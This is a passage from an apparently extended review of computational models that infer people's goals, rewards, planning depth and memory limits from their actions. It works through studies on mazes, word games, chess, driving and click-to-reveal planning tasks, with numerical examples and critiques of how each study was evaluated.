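The original agent always carries out its plan. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two more kinds of mistake. At each step, the agent may swap its goal for a similar one, such as a word with its letters in the wrong order, and later correct itself with the same probability. It may also make a random move instead of the planned one, which resembles the ε-greedy choice that fitted people's moves in the gem puzzles.

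Two experiments compared observers' judgments with the extended model and with a softmax baseline that had a penalty of 1 per step and a fitted β. In the first, 18 people watched 16 maze trajectories and, at several points in each, chose the gem or gems they thought were most likely to be the goal. In the second, 27 people each watched 10 of 16 trajectories in the lettered-blocks game and chose among five words. Both sets of trajectories included optimal behaviour and several kinds of mistake, and participants earned more for giving the true goal a higher probability.

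The model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with people's average judgments in the mazes and 0.86 in the block game, both higher than the correlations for softmax and for versions of the model with one kind of mistake removed. When a player wasted her key on the first of two doors, people recognised that she wanted the gem behind them, although they knew she could no longer get it. The softmax model's inferences shifted towards a gem she could reach without a key. When a player spelled "paer", people inferred that the intended word was "pear", while the softmax model gave more weight to "reap" because it could be spelled from there in fewer moves.

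The advantage depended on the type of mistake. In the mazes, softmax did slightly better on trajectories with slips, the errors it's meant to describe. In the block game, some of the simpler models slightly outperformed the full one on slips and on planning mistakes. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that the planning mistakes there were too short to matter, since the player had to undo only one or two actions. The corridor example shows why this is plausible, because under softmax one wrong step is fairly ordinary but four in a row are nearly impossible.

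The best-fitting β in the mazes was 0.125, the lowest value tested. At that value, a player choosing between two moves steps in the wrong direction 44% of the time. Softmax could match people's tolerance of long detours only by making the player's moves almost random.

Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's parameters to maximise the same correlation they reported, which tends to favour the model with more parameters. However, the full model also did better than its rivals at most of the other parameter settings they tried. The experiments are good evidence that observers distinguish between bad plans, confused goals and slips. More fundamentally, though, the researchers designed the trajectories themselves, so the experiments don't show how often people make each kind of mistake.

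Participants did not always notice the mistakes they had taken into account. When asked afterwards, 81% detected a mistake in the mazes and 70% in the block game. In the block game, they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. People may therefore interpret faulty behaviour correctly without being able to say what went wrong.

### When the goal could be almost anything

All these tests give the observer a short list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) removed the list from the block game. The player could be spelling any English word of three to eight letters, which left between 145 and 807 possible words, depending on the blocks.

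Their method proposes words that complete the letters already stacked, then checks each proposal against the player's actions. An observer who sees "i" on top of "n" and "k" may think of "pink". If the player next puts "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because she would have to move the "t" before using the "p". The method then lowers the weight of "pink" and usually drops the word. Because some words are more likely to be proposed than others, it also divides a new word's weight by the probability of proposing it.

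One hundred people each watched 8 of 16 scenarios and typed in their guesses. The researchers discarded 175 of the 800 sets of responses, mostly because people had never removed old guesses. They then measured the similarity between two sets of guesses on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Comparison with people's guesses | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Proposing words and checking them against the actions | 0.33 to 0.36 |
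| Exact inference over every possible word | 0.31 |
| Proposing words without checking | 0.30 to 0.32 |
| Other people's guesses | 0.44 |

The differences are modest. A similarity of 0.35 means two distributions share roughly 52% of their probability, compared with 47% for 0.31. The model fit best when limited to two words at a time, which suggests that people consider very few goals at once.

Here the observer is more limited than the player. The player model again uses softmax, with cost estimates from a search with a fixed budget of 100 steps. Larger budgets fitted people's judgments better, and A* search fitted slightly worse than a simple search of all nearby states. The researchers suggest that people may not simulate another person's search in detail when many goals are possible. Most scenarios showed sensible play, so there were also fewer planning errors to explain.

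Later work in this line has kept to simple planners. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) applies softmax to the estimated cost of the best plan after each action, and *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) uses the cost of the shortest path to each goal. This choice may reflect convenience as much as evidence, because a planner without random budgets is easier to compute.

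### Noise over subtasks and plan outlines

A person can also choose a poor way of doing something and then carry it out well. Cundy and Filan represent this by adding "options" to the ordinary actions. An option is a ready-made routine for part of a task, such as driving to a familiar place. The person chooses among options and single actions by softmax, and the options have their own, higher β.

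Having two values of β matters more than grouping the steps. Suppose that someone takes three steps in the wrong direction and three back, with a reward of −1 per step. An option with this detour has exp(−6β) times the weight of the same option without it. Choosing the three wrong steps separately gives the same factor, because each one lowers the total reward by 2 and exp(−2β) × exp(−2β) × exp(−2β) = exp(−6β). With a single β, softmax therefore can't make the detour more likely without making every other step more erratic.

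In the link-clicking game Wikispeedia, Cundy and Filan used β = 0.4 for choosing an option and β = 3.0 for carrying it out. In a corridor with a reward of −1 per step, someone with β = 0.4 goes the wrong way on 31% of steps and completes ten steps without an error 2% of the time, compared with 98% at β = 3.0. A person with both values can therefore choose the wrong destination and still walk directly to it.

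An observer sees the clicks but not the options behind them, so the model adds up the probabilities of every way to divide the clicks into options and single actions. The test measured how often the model distinguished the true target from a random article at the same distance from the player's position. Adding options for reaching about 150 popular articles raised accuracy from 62% to 66%. Cundy and Filan excluded all games in which the player used the back button, which may have removed many of the clearest cases of players abandoning a plan.

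Cundy and Filan also simulated a taxi driver who had familiar destinations, and tried to infer which squares were free to drive through. From five trips, their model gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for softmax over single actions. The model was given a list of 16 possible destinations and told that the driver used at most three, but not which ones. The data came from the same kind of planner that the model assumes, so this mainly shows how much inference can suffer when a model assumes the wrong planner. The number of ways to divide a trajectory also grows exponentially, and they could not infer an unknown set of 150 options in the same way.

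Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, put the two levels of noise into a model of someone demonstrating a task to a robot. The demonstrator first picks a plan outline, such as "move the coaster, then put the mug on it", and then a particular movement that carries it out. Movements with a lower cost C are more likely, with inverse temperature β_move. The cost of an outline is

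F = −(1/β_move) log E[exp(−β_move C)],

where E averages over possible movements and those that fail count as zero. The probability of an outline is proportional to exp(−β_plan F).

This favours outlines that offer many low-cost ways to succeed. Suppose one outline has ten equally common movements, one with a cost of 4 and nine with a cost of 10, while another has ten that each have a cost of 5. With both inverse temperatures at 1, F is 6.3 for the first outline and 5 for the second, so the demonstrator picks the second 78% of the time, even though the first contains the lowest-cost movement. If the two inverse temperatures are equal, the probability of a complete movement is proportional to exp(−βC) times its base frequency, and the model reduces to a distribution over trajectories like that of Ziebart and colleagues. Separate values allow for people who choose a poor approach and execute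 it well, or the reverse.

One method for inferring a task from one to three demonstrations uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to propose short programs that describe the demonstrator's intent. A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would be if the program were right. The scores are approximate because it is impossible to list every plan outline and movement. In a two-dimensional test with simple spatial tasks, the inferred programs succeeded in new scenes 59% of the time after three demonstrations, compared with 22% without the planner's scores. On four tasks with a real robot arm, the planned behaviour succeeded 57% of the time with the scores and 10% without them.

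These gains show that checking explanations against a planner helps. They provide little evidence about the noise model, because the baseline had no model of rational action. Zandonati and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would compare separate values of β_plan and β_move with a single shared value on the same demonstrations.

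## Inferring how much a person plans from what they do

In their tests on mazes and word games, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose the distribution of search budgets themselves and assumed it was the same for every player. But people differ in how much they search, and an observer can rarely measure this directly. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate both the budget and the reward from behaviour.

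The paper illustrates the idea with two versions of a maze that contains an orange star and a blue star. The agent walks to the orange star when both are easy to find, but settles for the blue one when the route to the orange star takes more search to find. The best route to the orange star is equally long in both versions. Softmax depends only on the true values, so it predicts the same behaviour in each. A planner that stops searching early may find the route in the first version and miss it in the second.

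### A hidden budget behind each action

The latent inference budget model needs a planner, such as a tree search, that runs for longer when its budget b is larger. Each person or group i has a distribution over budgets, pᵢ(b). Before every action, the person draws a budget from this distribution, runs the planner for that long and chooses an action using its estimates. An observer sees the action but not the budget, and therefore adds up the possibilities:

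P(a | s) = Σ pᵢ(b) P(a | s, b, R), with the sum running over all budgets b.

The modeller then looks for the reward R and the distributions pᵢ that make the recorded actions most probable.

In the earlier choice, L gives −1 now and +10 at the next step, while R gives +2 now and then nothing. With β = 1, a planner that examines only one step chooses R 95% of the time, and one that examines both steps chooses it 0.09% of the time. If someone examines one step on 60% of occasions and both steps on 40%, the probability of R is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.0009, or 57%, whereas softmax on the true values could never put it above 50%.

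Because the person draws a new budget for every action, only the distribution of budgets persists. The predictions are different if each person has one fixed depth and 60% of people examine a single step:

| Choices seen so far | Probability of R next, new budget each time | Probability of R next, one depth per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 57% |
| R | 57% | 95% |
| L | 57% | 6% |

The probability of choosing R ten times in a row is 0.4% if the budget changes each time and 37% if each person has a fixed depth. A fixed depth therefore produces consistent errors, as the Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) does, but it also links unrelated decisions. Someone who chooses R probably looks only one step ahead, so an observer should expect her to make the same kind of mistake in other tasks. The BPD allows this inference only if the two decisions combine to affect the return.

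The two versions are the same when the distribution puts all its weight on one budget. An observer who doesn't know someone's distribution can also learn it from past actions, and will then predict that a person who has often chosen R will often choose it again. Within a single task, though, errors come in shorter runs than the replanning agent's. In the corridor example, that agent had a 20% chance of setting off towards the locked door, and if it did, it took all four steps of its plan. If it drew a new budget at every step, with the same 20% chance of a mistake each time, it would take all four wrong steps once in 625 attempts.

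### Why the sum is cheap to compute

Calculating the sum directly requires a separate search for every possible budget. With budgets from 1 to 100 steps, finding the probability of one action takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps of search, and fitting the model means repeating the calculation for thousands of actions.

Jacob and colleagues avoid most of this work by using anytime algorithms, which improve their answer step by step and can return an action whenever they stop. Each step builds on the one before, so a single 100-step search also produces the results for all smaller budgets. The modeller records the action probabilities after each step and weights them by pᵢ(b), so computing the whole sum takes 100 search steps instead of 5,050.

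In the L and R example, a single two-step search gives both figures the modeller needs, 95% after the first step and 0.09% after the second.

Breadth-first search, which examines all the states one step away before those two steps away, is an anytime algorithm. Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree one position at a time, is another. The shortcut would not work for a planner that divides up its time in advance, because its first 40 planning steps would depend on whether it was given 40 or 100.

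### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues tested the model on simulated agents in mazes, on people describing colours to each other, and on online chess games. The table shows how often the top-ranked option was the true one. The comparison model is softmax with a fitted β in the first two tests and a search with a different fitted parameter in chess.

| Test | Groups with their own distribution | Inferred budget | Fitted rival | Budget of zero |
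|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, next move | Simulated agents | 44% | 20% | 5% |
| Colours, the speaker's target | Skill | 84.0% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Colours, the speaker's target | Difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| Colours, the listener's choice | Skill | 83.1% | 82.3% | 80.4% |
| Colours, the listener's choice | Difficulty | 82.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Chess, next move | Player's rating | 44.2% | 43.8% | 42.1% |
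| Chess, next move | Opponent's rating | 44.2% | 43.8% | 42.1% |
| Chess, next move | Time allowed | 44.2% | 43.6% | 42.1% |

The mazes had five exits with different rewards, and the five simulated agents had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The model recovered these budgets almost perfectly. But Jacob and colleagues generated the agents' behaviour with the process the model assumes, so the result mainly shows that the estimation works when its assumptions hold.

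The maze comparison also puts softmax at a disadvantage. Softmax did worse than random guessing among the four directions, which would be right 25% of the time. The softmax baseline values each move by the reward of the best exit reachable after it, with no penalty for distance. If routes can double back, the best exit is reachable after any move, so all moves have the same value. This would explain the low accuracy and why the fitted β hardly differed between agents with very different budgets. A baseline with a penalty for each step would have been a fairer test.

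In the colour game, a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. The planning budget is the number of rounds in which players reason about each other. Suppose two of the colours are purple, one more bluish than the other. A literal listener might pick either with equal probability on hearing "purple", and the bluish one 80% of the time on hearing "blue". A speaker who takes this into account chooses each word in proportion to the chance that the listener will pick the right colour. For the bluish colour she says "blue" with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62%, and for the other she says "purple" with probability 0.5/(0.2 + 0.5), or 71%. A listener who reasons about such a speaker will interpret "purple" as the less bluish colour 65% of the time, compared with 50% for the literal listener.

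The data came from 948 recorded games with about 50 rounds each. Inferring the budget gave almost the same accuracy as softmax when players were grouped by skill, and lower accuracy when rounds were grouped by difficulty. In one case it did worse than the literal model, which does no reasoning. The test set had about 4,700 rounds, so the sampling error on each score is roughly half a percentage point, and the results do not clearly favour either model. The larger gain in predicting the listener's choice, from 82.3% to 83.1%, also reverses when rounds are grouped by difficulty.

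Chess provides the largest search problem. Jacob and colleagues first trained a neural network on about six million moves from an online chess site. It learned to imitate players' moves and to estimate the value of positions. They then used it to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly examines the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c p₀(a) √N / (n(a) + 1).

Q(a) is the current estimate of the move's value, p₀(a) the probability from imitation, n(a) the number of times the search has already examined the move, and N the total for all moves. The second term favours moves that people often play but the search has not examined much. Suppose c = 1, the search has examined move A 80 times and move B 20 times, and p₀ is 60% for A and 40% for B. The second term is then 0.07 for A and 0.19 for B, so the search examines B next unless A's estimated value is at least 0.12 higher than B's.

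The rival model in the chess test fits c instead of the budget, so the test is not a comparison with softmax. Lowering c and raising the budget both make the player rely more on search and less on imitation, which may explain why the scores are close. Inferring the budget raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, or between 40 and 65 of the 12,040 test moves. The sampling error on each score is about 0.45 points. The difference between the models may be more reliable than this suggests because both faced the same positions, but Jacob and colleagues give no error bars. Inferring the budget did better in all three groupings, though these are different ways of dividing the same moves. Search made a bigger difference, raising accuracy from 42.1% for imitation alone to 43.6% with a fixed budget of 100.

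### Budgets, skill and thinking time

The inferred budgets are also meant to be informative in themselves. In chess, they rise with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. In the colour game, the model describes the weakest players as entirely literal and the stronger ones as a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who consider the listener. It infers reasoning about the listener only in the most difficult rounds.

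A fitted β could also show that stronger players make fewer serious mistakes. A budget describes the difference more specifically, as an ability to find moves that take longer to discover, and could help predict where a particular player will need advice. Jacob and colleagues suggest that an assistant could give an agent with a small budget a hint at the start of a maze, where the route is hard to see. They do not test whether budgets estimated in one setting predict behaviour in another. Successful prediction would be stronger evidence that the budgets measure something about the players.

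The correlations have other possible explanations. Online chess players usually face opponents of similar strength, so the increases with the player's rating and with the opponent's rating are largely the same finding. In the colour game, skill is the share of rounds that a pair won, which depends on how informative the speaker's descriptions were, so its association with descriptions that take the listener into account is partly built in. The correlation with thinking time is more convincing because the rules of the game set that time, and laboratory experiments have also found shallower planning under time pressure. But players choose their format, and those who prefer slow games may differ in other ways.

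The chess budgets describe large groups rather than individual players, and they depend on the value network. If the network misses something strong players see at a glance, the model can compensate by searching longer. Jacob and colleagues fixed the reward in chess before fitting the budgets, so only the mazes and the colour game tested whether reward and budget can be estimated together.

### Planning depth that varies with the state

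Using one budget distribution per group doesn't account for the situation a player is in. Other models use a single planning depth for each person, each journey or a whole data set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the depth change from moment to moment, so a driver can look further ahead near another car than on an empty road.

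They build on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which one network learns a reward while another learns a policy for it. Their version trains several policies, one for each planning depth h, and all of them pursue the same reward. A further network, the router, gives each depth a probability p(h | s) that depends on the state. The predicted action probabilities are

P(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) π_h(a | s), with the sum running over the depths h.

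They fit the model separately to each participant:

1. Every policy plays the task and produces simulated actions.
2. A discriminator compares these with the participant's actions. It calculates the probability that an action came from the participant as exp(r) / (exp(r) + π), where r is the learned reward and π the average probability that the policies give the action. Training it raises the reward of actions that the participant takes more often than the policies do.
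3. Each policy learns to earn more of the new reward, and the process repeats for thousands of rounds.
4. Once the reward and the policies have settled, the router learns which mixture of policies makes the participant's recorded actions most probable.

Depth here means the number of future steps whose rewards directly train the policy, not the number of steps in a search tree. The policy for depth h learns from the rewards of the next h steps, and a "critic" network estimates the rewards after that, as a heuristic value does in tree search. Kim and colleagues show that with a perfectly accurate critic, the expected training signal would be the same at every depth. In practice the depths differ because critics make errors, and a policy with a short depth relies more on its critic. Kim and colleagues therefore call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight.

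The policies nevertheless differed in a plausible way. In a simulated driving task, policies with greater planning depth braked more and accelerated less, and the share of episodes ending in a crash fell from about 87% at a depth of 12 steps to 78% at 24.

### Crossing roads and overtaking cars

In the model's first data set, 52 participants crossed roads in a game with a 30-second limit. They could move in four directions or do nothing, and lost points if a car hit them. The available planning depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. The second data set comes from an earlier study in which 47 participants drove along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake every other car. Its planning depths ranged from 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Kim and colleagues held out 8 of the 40 shared road maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios for testing.

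| Model | Crossing, cross-entropy | Crossing, top-1 | Highway, cross-entropy | Highway, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.95 | 68.9% | 0.62 | 79.4% |
| Time-to-collision rule | 1.17 | 48.5% | 0.67 | 79.4% |
| Mixture of depths, varying with the state | 1.58 | 64.7% | 1.51 | 71.8% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed in each episode | 1.66 | 61.7% | 1.74 | 67.5% |
| One depth | 2.11 | 61.0% | 2.68 | 65.4% |
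| Standard adversarial method, no depth limit | 15.67 | 54.9% | 4.42 | 62.9% |
| Uniform guess | 1.61 | 20% | 1.61 | 20% |

The state-dependent model was the most accurate of the methods that infer a reward. For road crossing, its top-ranked action was right far more often than a uniform guess, but its cross-entropy was almost the same, so it must have given some of the participants' actions very low probabilities. Behaviour cloning predicted better than the state-dependent model in both tasks. A simple rule that looks up how often people take each action, given how soon they would hit another car, also predicted better on the highway.

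Another reason the highway accuracy is hard to interpret is that participants neither steered nor changed speed on 79.4% of the held-out steps. A model that always predicted no steering or speed change would be as accurate as behaviour cloning and more accurate than the state-dependent model.

Much of its gain over the standard method comes from averaging several policies rather than from choosing the right depth. Suppose, for example, that two policies each give the correct action a probability of 90% half the time and 0.01% the other half, and that they are never both wrong at once. Either policy alone has a cross-entropy of 4.7. Their average always gives the correct action a probability of 45%, which lowers the cross-entropy to 0.8 without any information about which policy to trust.

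Kim and colleagues measured how much the router contributes on the highway by replacing it with equal weights. In one training run, cross-entropy was 4.39 for the standard method, 2.69 with one depth, 1.53 with an equal mixture and 1.44 with the router, so the equal mixture achieved 97% of the total reduction. Top-1 accuracy was 62.4% for the standard method, 68.8% with the equal mixture and 72.0% with the router, so the equal mixture achieved two thirds of the total gain. Letting the mixture vary with the state improves predictions, but by much less than comparing the router with the standard method suggests.

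A baseline that averaged several policies of the same depth would show whether different depths are needed, but none of the baselines does this. Option-GAIL, an imitation method that switches between policies without limiting their depth, might have helped to answer this question. However, it ranked the right action first in only 36% of cases in the crossing task and 17% on the highway, where its discriminator had largely failed to learn, so its results provide little evidence about switching in general.

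The experiments also leave open whether a person keeps the same planning depth from one step to the next. In the version with fixed weights, the probability of each depth stays the same throughout an episode, but each action comes from the whole mixture. As in the latent budget model, a participant's earlier actions in the episode do not change the prediction once the weights are known. A version that drew one depth and kept it for the whole episode would test persistence directly.

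Kim and colleagues had the models play the game as well as predict single actions. Participants reached the other side in 52% of the held-out crossing episodes. The standard method succeeded 27 percentage points more often than the participants, and the state-dependent model 8 points more often. Behaviour cloning succeeded 14 points less often than the participants when it sampled its actions, and 8 points more often when it always took the most likely one. The state-dependent model thus came close to people's overall success rate without copying their actions directly, but it used about four times as much computation as the standard method.

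The planning assumption had little effect on the learned reward. The rewards from the standard and state-dependent methods had an average correlation of 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway, not far from the correlations between repeated runs of the same method. The two methods agree, but both could be wrong about what the participants wanted.

### Inferred depth and personality

If inferred depth reflects a stable trait, it might correlate with measures taken outside the task. In the crossing task, inferred depth varied less among participants with higher anxiety scores (r = −0.30, p = 0.033), but this correlation weakened and was no longer significant after adjusting for how well they played. In the highway task, a car ahead changed inferred depth more for participants with higher impulsivity scores (r = 0.29, p = 0.048, or r = 0.42 after adjusting for performance). The corresponding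 correlation in the crossing task had the opposite sign and was not significant. Kim and colleagues note that people generally shifted to shallower policies near cars when crossing and to deeper ones when driving, so more impulsive participants may have shifted further in the usual direction.

These results are too unstable to establish that the model measures a personal trait. Training it again on the same highway data often changed which participants had the largest shifts. Reliability was only 0.17 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one run on the crossing data, stopping the router's training earlier changed the correlation with anxiety from −0.30 to zero. Kim and colleagues propose deliberately changing how far ahead people plan, for example with time pressure, and checking whether the inferred depth changes accordingly.

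### Forgetting instead of shallow planning

A person who plans well can still act badly because she has forgotten something. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, infer this kind of memory limit by modelling an agent whose memories decay but who makes the best use of what remains.

Their task is a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, and the agent earns a reward by going to the arm at the top that has the same object. At every step, the agent forgets each sighting of the object with probability θ. An agent with θ = 0 looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4 it looks several times before leaving, and at θ = 0.7 it sometimes turns back to check. At θ = 1 it guesses without looking, because looking would waste time.

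The repeated looks are sensible for a forgetful agent. With θ = 0.4, a memory has a 22% chance (0.6³) of surviving three steps. If the agent sees the object on three successive steps, the chance that at least one memory remains three steps after the last sighting is 37%. An observer who assumed perfect memory would see the extra looks as mistakes.

The observer has to infer both the decay rate θ and what the agent currently remembers. Zhu and colleagues do this with two levels of particles, the weighted guesses also used to infer goals and plans. Each outer particle is a possible value of θ and has its own set of inner particles, each a possible state of the agent's memory. After every action, the method gives more weight to the values of θ whose simulated memories made that action likely.

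The average error in the estimate of θ had fallen by 90% by step 45 and was 0.009 after 100 steps. The method could be slow to distinguish values such as 0.4 and 0.6, because agents with different memory limits often take the same actions. The test used only agents simulated from the assumed model, with 11 possible values of θ, and the observer knew exactly how the maze worked. It shows that the method can recover the limit under favourable conditions, but not that real forgetting follows the model.

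Zhu and colleagues also trained a simulated assistant that could remind the agent of what it had seen or, for a larger penalty, suggest an action. The assistant mostly left agents with good memories alone and gave reminders to moderately forgetful ones. It suggested actions to agents that forgot almost immediately, since they would have forgotten a reminder before they could use it. A model that treats the agent's errors as random would not distinguish between these needs.

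### Choosing a task that reveals the limit

How well an observer can infer a person's planning limit depends on the task. If L gives +5 now instead of −1, one-step and two-step planners will both usually choose it. If the two types are equally common, learning a person's depth with certainty provides one bit of information. At β = 1, a single choice provides an average of 0.86 bits in the original task but only 0.02 in the changed one. An observer could still tell the two types apart in the changed task, but only slowly. One-step planners choose R about 5% of the time there and two-step planners almost never do, so an observer would need to see about 60 choices by a one-step planner to have a 95% chance of seeing R at least once.

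In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) use this measure to choose tasks before collecting data. They simulate people with different limits in each task and calculate how much the resulting behaviour would reduce an observer's uncertainty. Repeating the full calculation for many tasks is slow, so they train a neural network to approximate it. The network ranks the tasks in much the same order as the full calculation.

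Their tasks are versions of Mouselab, in which a participant clicks on a branching diagram to uncover rewards and then chooses a path through it. Each click deducts one point, and the clicks show which possibilities the participant considered. The simulated people differ in how many steps they look ahead and how many uncovered rewards they can remember. When they exceed their memory limit, they forget the oldest rewards and plan as though they had never seen them. Poor memory can resemble shallow planning, because in both cases the person leaves out rewards further along a path.

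Dubey and colleagues found no single diagram that was best for every purpose. The diagram that reduces uncertainty most on average may not be the one that most reliably identifies the true limit, or the one that provides the most information for the effort. So far they have tested the approach only on simulated people, whose behaviour follows the same model the observer uses.

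## Planning effort as a rational trade-off

A planning budget or depth fitted to someone's choices describes how much she planned in one task, but it doesn't explain why she planned that much or predict how much she will plan in the next. Resource rationality is an attempt to derive the amount from the hypothesis that people use limited mental resources in the way that best balances reward against the effort of thinking. If the hypothesis is right, planning depth depends on how much is at stake, where the important outcomes lie and how much effort each further thought takes.

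### Choosing what to think about

The theory treats planning as a second decision problem, called the metalevel problem, which a person faces before the ordinary one. It is a Markov decision process with the following parts:

- The states are what the person has worked out so far.
- The actions are further computations, such as working out the reward at one future location, and the option to stop.
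- The transition probabilities describe what each computation might reveal.
- The reward is −λ for each computation, where λ is its cost in effort or time. When the person stops, it is the expected return of the best plan she has found.

Write m for what the person has worked out, c for a computation and m′ for what she knows after it. The values of stopping and of continuing are

Q(m, stop) = the highest expected return of any plan, given m

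Q(m, c) = −λ + E[the highest value of any option at m′, including stopping].

The value of a computation c is Q(m, c) − Q(m, stop). *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes this as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of deliberation. A resource-rational person carries out the computation with the highest value and stops when no computation has a positive value.

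A planning strategy is a rule for choosing computations, such as searching to a fixed depth or pruning after a loss. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies* defines the best rule for an environment as the one that best trades off the expected quality of the decision against the expected effort of reaching it.

### When another look is worth its cost

Suppose a woman has to choose between two routes, left and right. Each hides one reward, which is −10, −5, +5 or +10 with equal probability, and she loses 2 points for each reward she looks at. Without looking, she expects 0 from either route.

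If she looks at the left route, half the time she finds a gain, which averages 7.5, and takes that route. The other half of the time she takes the right route, from which she still expects 0. Looking therefore raises her expected reward from 0 to 3.75, and subtracting the penalty of 2 for looking leaves a value of 1.75.

A second look is not worth 2 points, whatever the first one shows. If she has found +5 on the left, only a +10 on the right would change her choice. She has a one in four chance of finding it and would gain 5 points, so the average gain is 1.25 and the second look has a net value of −0.75. The net value is the same if she has found −5, because then only a −10 on the right would send her back to the left. If she has found +10 or −10, nothing on the right could improve her choice.

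The cost of a look therefore determines how much she plans:

| Cost of a look | What she does | Average number of looks |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3.75 | Chooses at random | 0 |
| Between 1.25 and 3.75 | Looks once | 1 |
| Below 1.25 | Looks again if the first reward was +5 or −5 | 1.5 |

The same reasoning predicts when planning depth will change. Suppose each route now has two rewards in succession, and she has to look at the first before the second. She still loses 2 points for each look. If every reward is +1 or −1, looking loses her more points than it gains on average, however much she does, so she doesn't plan at all. If the second reward on each route is +20 or −20 instead, looking at both rewards on the left route gains her 10 points on average and loses her 4, so she plans two steps ahead. A planner with a fixed depth of 1 would look only at the first reward in both tasks and miss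 the ±20 rewards.

In the second task, the first look gains her only 0.5 points on average if she stops there. If she judged each look as though it were her last, she would never start, even though the two looks together have a value of 6. The value of a computation therefore has to include the later computations it makes possible.

### A task that makes planning visible

Callaway and colleagues (2022) tested the theory with a click-to-reveal task like the one Dubey and colleagues later used with simulated people. Participants steered a cartoon spider through a web, making three moves and collecting a reward at each location they reached. The 16 rewards were hidden at first, and each was −10, −5, +5 or +10 with equal probability. Before moving, participants could reveal rewards by clicking on locations next to the start or to one they had already revealed. They had to wait three seconds after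 each click.

The moves alone are weak evidence of how someone planned. There were only eight routes through the web, but participants could click to reveal the rewards in over 2.7 billion different sequences, so the clicks are more informative. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* compares clicking in a similar task, where participants pay a fee for each click, to consulting a map before a road trip.

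The researchers compared several kinds of model:

- The **optimal model** calculates the value of every possible click and of stopping. Its main free parameter is the cost of a click.
- The **myopic model** judges each click as though the person had to stop straight after it.
- The **random model** clicks anywhere and stops with a fixed probability.
- The **heuristic models** use one of three search orders: breadth-first, best-first (as in the four-in-a-row model) or depth-first, where the planner follows one route to its end before trying another.

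Each search order could be combined with any of four ways to limit planning. The planner could stop when a route was good enough, stop when the best route was far enough ahead of the next best, drop routes that looked bad, or ignore locations beyond a certain depth. This gave 48 heuristic models.

All the models allow for noise. In the optimal model, one softmax turns the values of the possible clicks into probabilities, and another governs when to stop. The model therefore still uses softmax, but applies it to what the person thinks about rather than to how she moves. Callaway and colleagues fitted every model to each participant separately and scored it on rounds left out of the fitting, so extra parameters that captured only chance patterns did not improve a model's score.

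In the first experiment, 95 participants each played 25 rounds. They earned 4.94 points more per round than random clicking would have, and only 0.92 fewer than the best strategy with the same number of clicks. In this task the optimal strategy resembles best-first search. Participants clicked on a route that currently looked best 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking.

The optimal model also predicts that people who click more should follow best-first search less closely. If the penalty for each click is large, a moderately good route is enough to justify stopping, so a person should keep exploring the route that looks best so far. If the penalty is small, only an exceptional route justifies stopping early, and an unexplored route may be more likely to provide one. Participants showed the predicted pattern (ρ = −0.48, or −0.35 after allowing for the same tendency in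 random clicking).

Like the optimal planner, participants were more likely to stop planning when the best route was good and when it was well ahead of the next best. But the size of this lead affected them much less than it should have. An increase of one standard deviation in the lead raised the log-odds of stopping by 1.68 for participants and by 4.64 for the optimal planner.

The optimal model predicted the clicks best overall, with a log-likelihood more than 1,250 units higher than that of any best-first model. But it was the best model for only 45 individual participants, while some version of best-first search was best for 41 and another model for the remaining 9. Best-first search had 16 versions, which gave it more chances to match someone. It also earned nearly as much as the optimal strategy in this task, and the two are hard to tell apart when they recommend almost the same clicks.

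### Changing where the large rewards lie

The second experiment distinguished between the strategies by changing the environment. The web now had four separate paths of five locations each. In one version, gains or losses of up to 20 points could appear only at the first location on each path. In another, the last location held either +20 or −40, and the others +1 or −1. In a third, all locations had the same range of rewards as in the first experiment. Different participants played each version, 298 in all.

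When the large rewards are at the end, it takes five clicks to find out whether a path is good. But once a participant has found a +20, no other path can end better, so it makes sense to follow one path to its end before trying another. When the large rewards are at the start, it makes sense to look only at the beginning of each path. As the optimal model predicted, participants searched depth-first when the large rewards were at the end and breadth-first when they were at the start. The difference was already visible in whether their second click continued along the same path as their first.

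A third experiment used the original web again but let 291 participants click anywhere at any time. A fourth, with 93 participants, replaced the web with a map of 11 cities. Participants planned a route to a given destination and looked up hotel prices by typing city names. The table shows which model best predicted the clicks or look-ups and its margin over the second-best model.

| Experiment | Where large rewards could appear | Best model | Lead in log-likelihood |
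|---|---|---|---|
| 1, web | Anywhere | Optimal | Over 1,250 |
| 2, separate paths | Start | Optimal | 1,276 |
| 2, separate paths | Anywhere | Best-first, stopping when one path is well ahead | 2,150 |
| 2, separate paths | End | Optimal | 606 |
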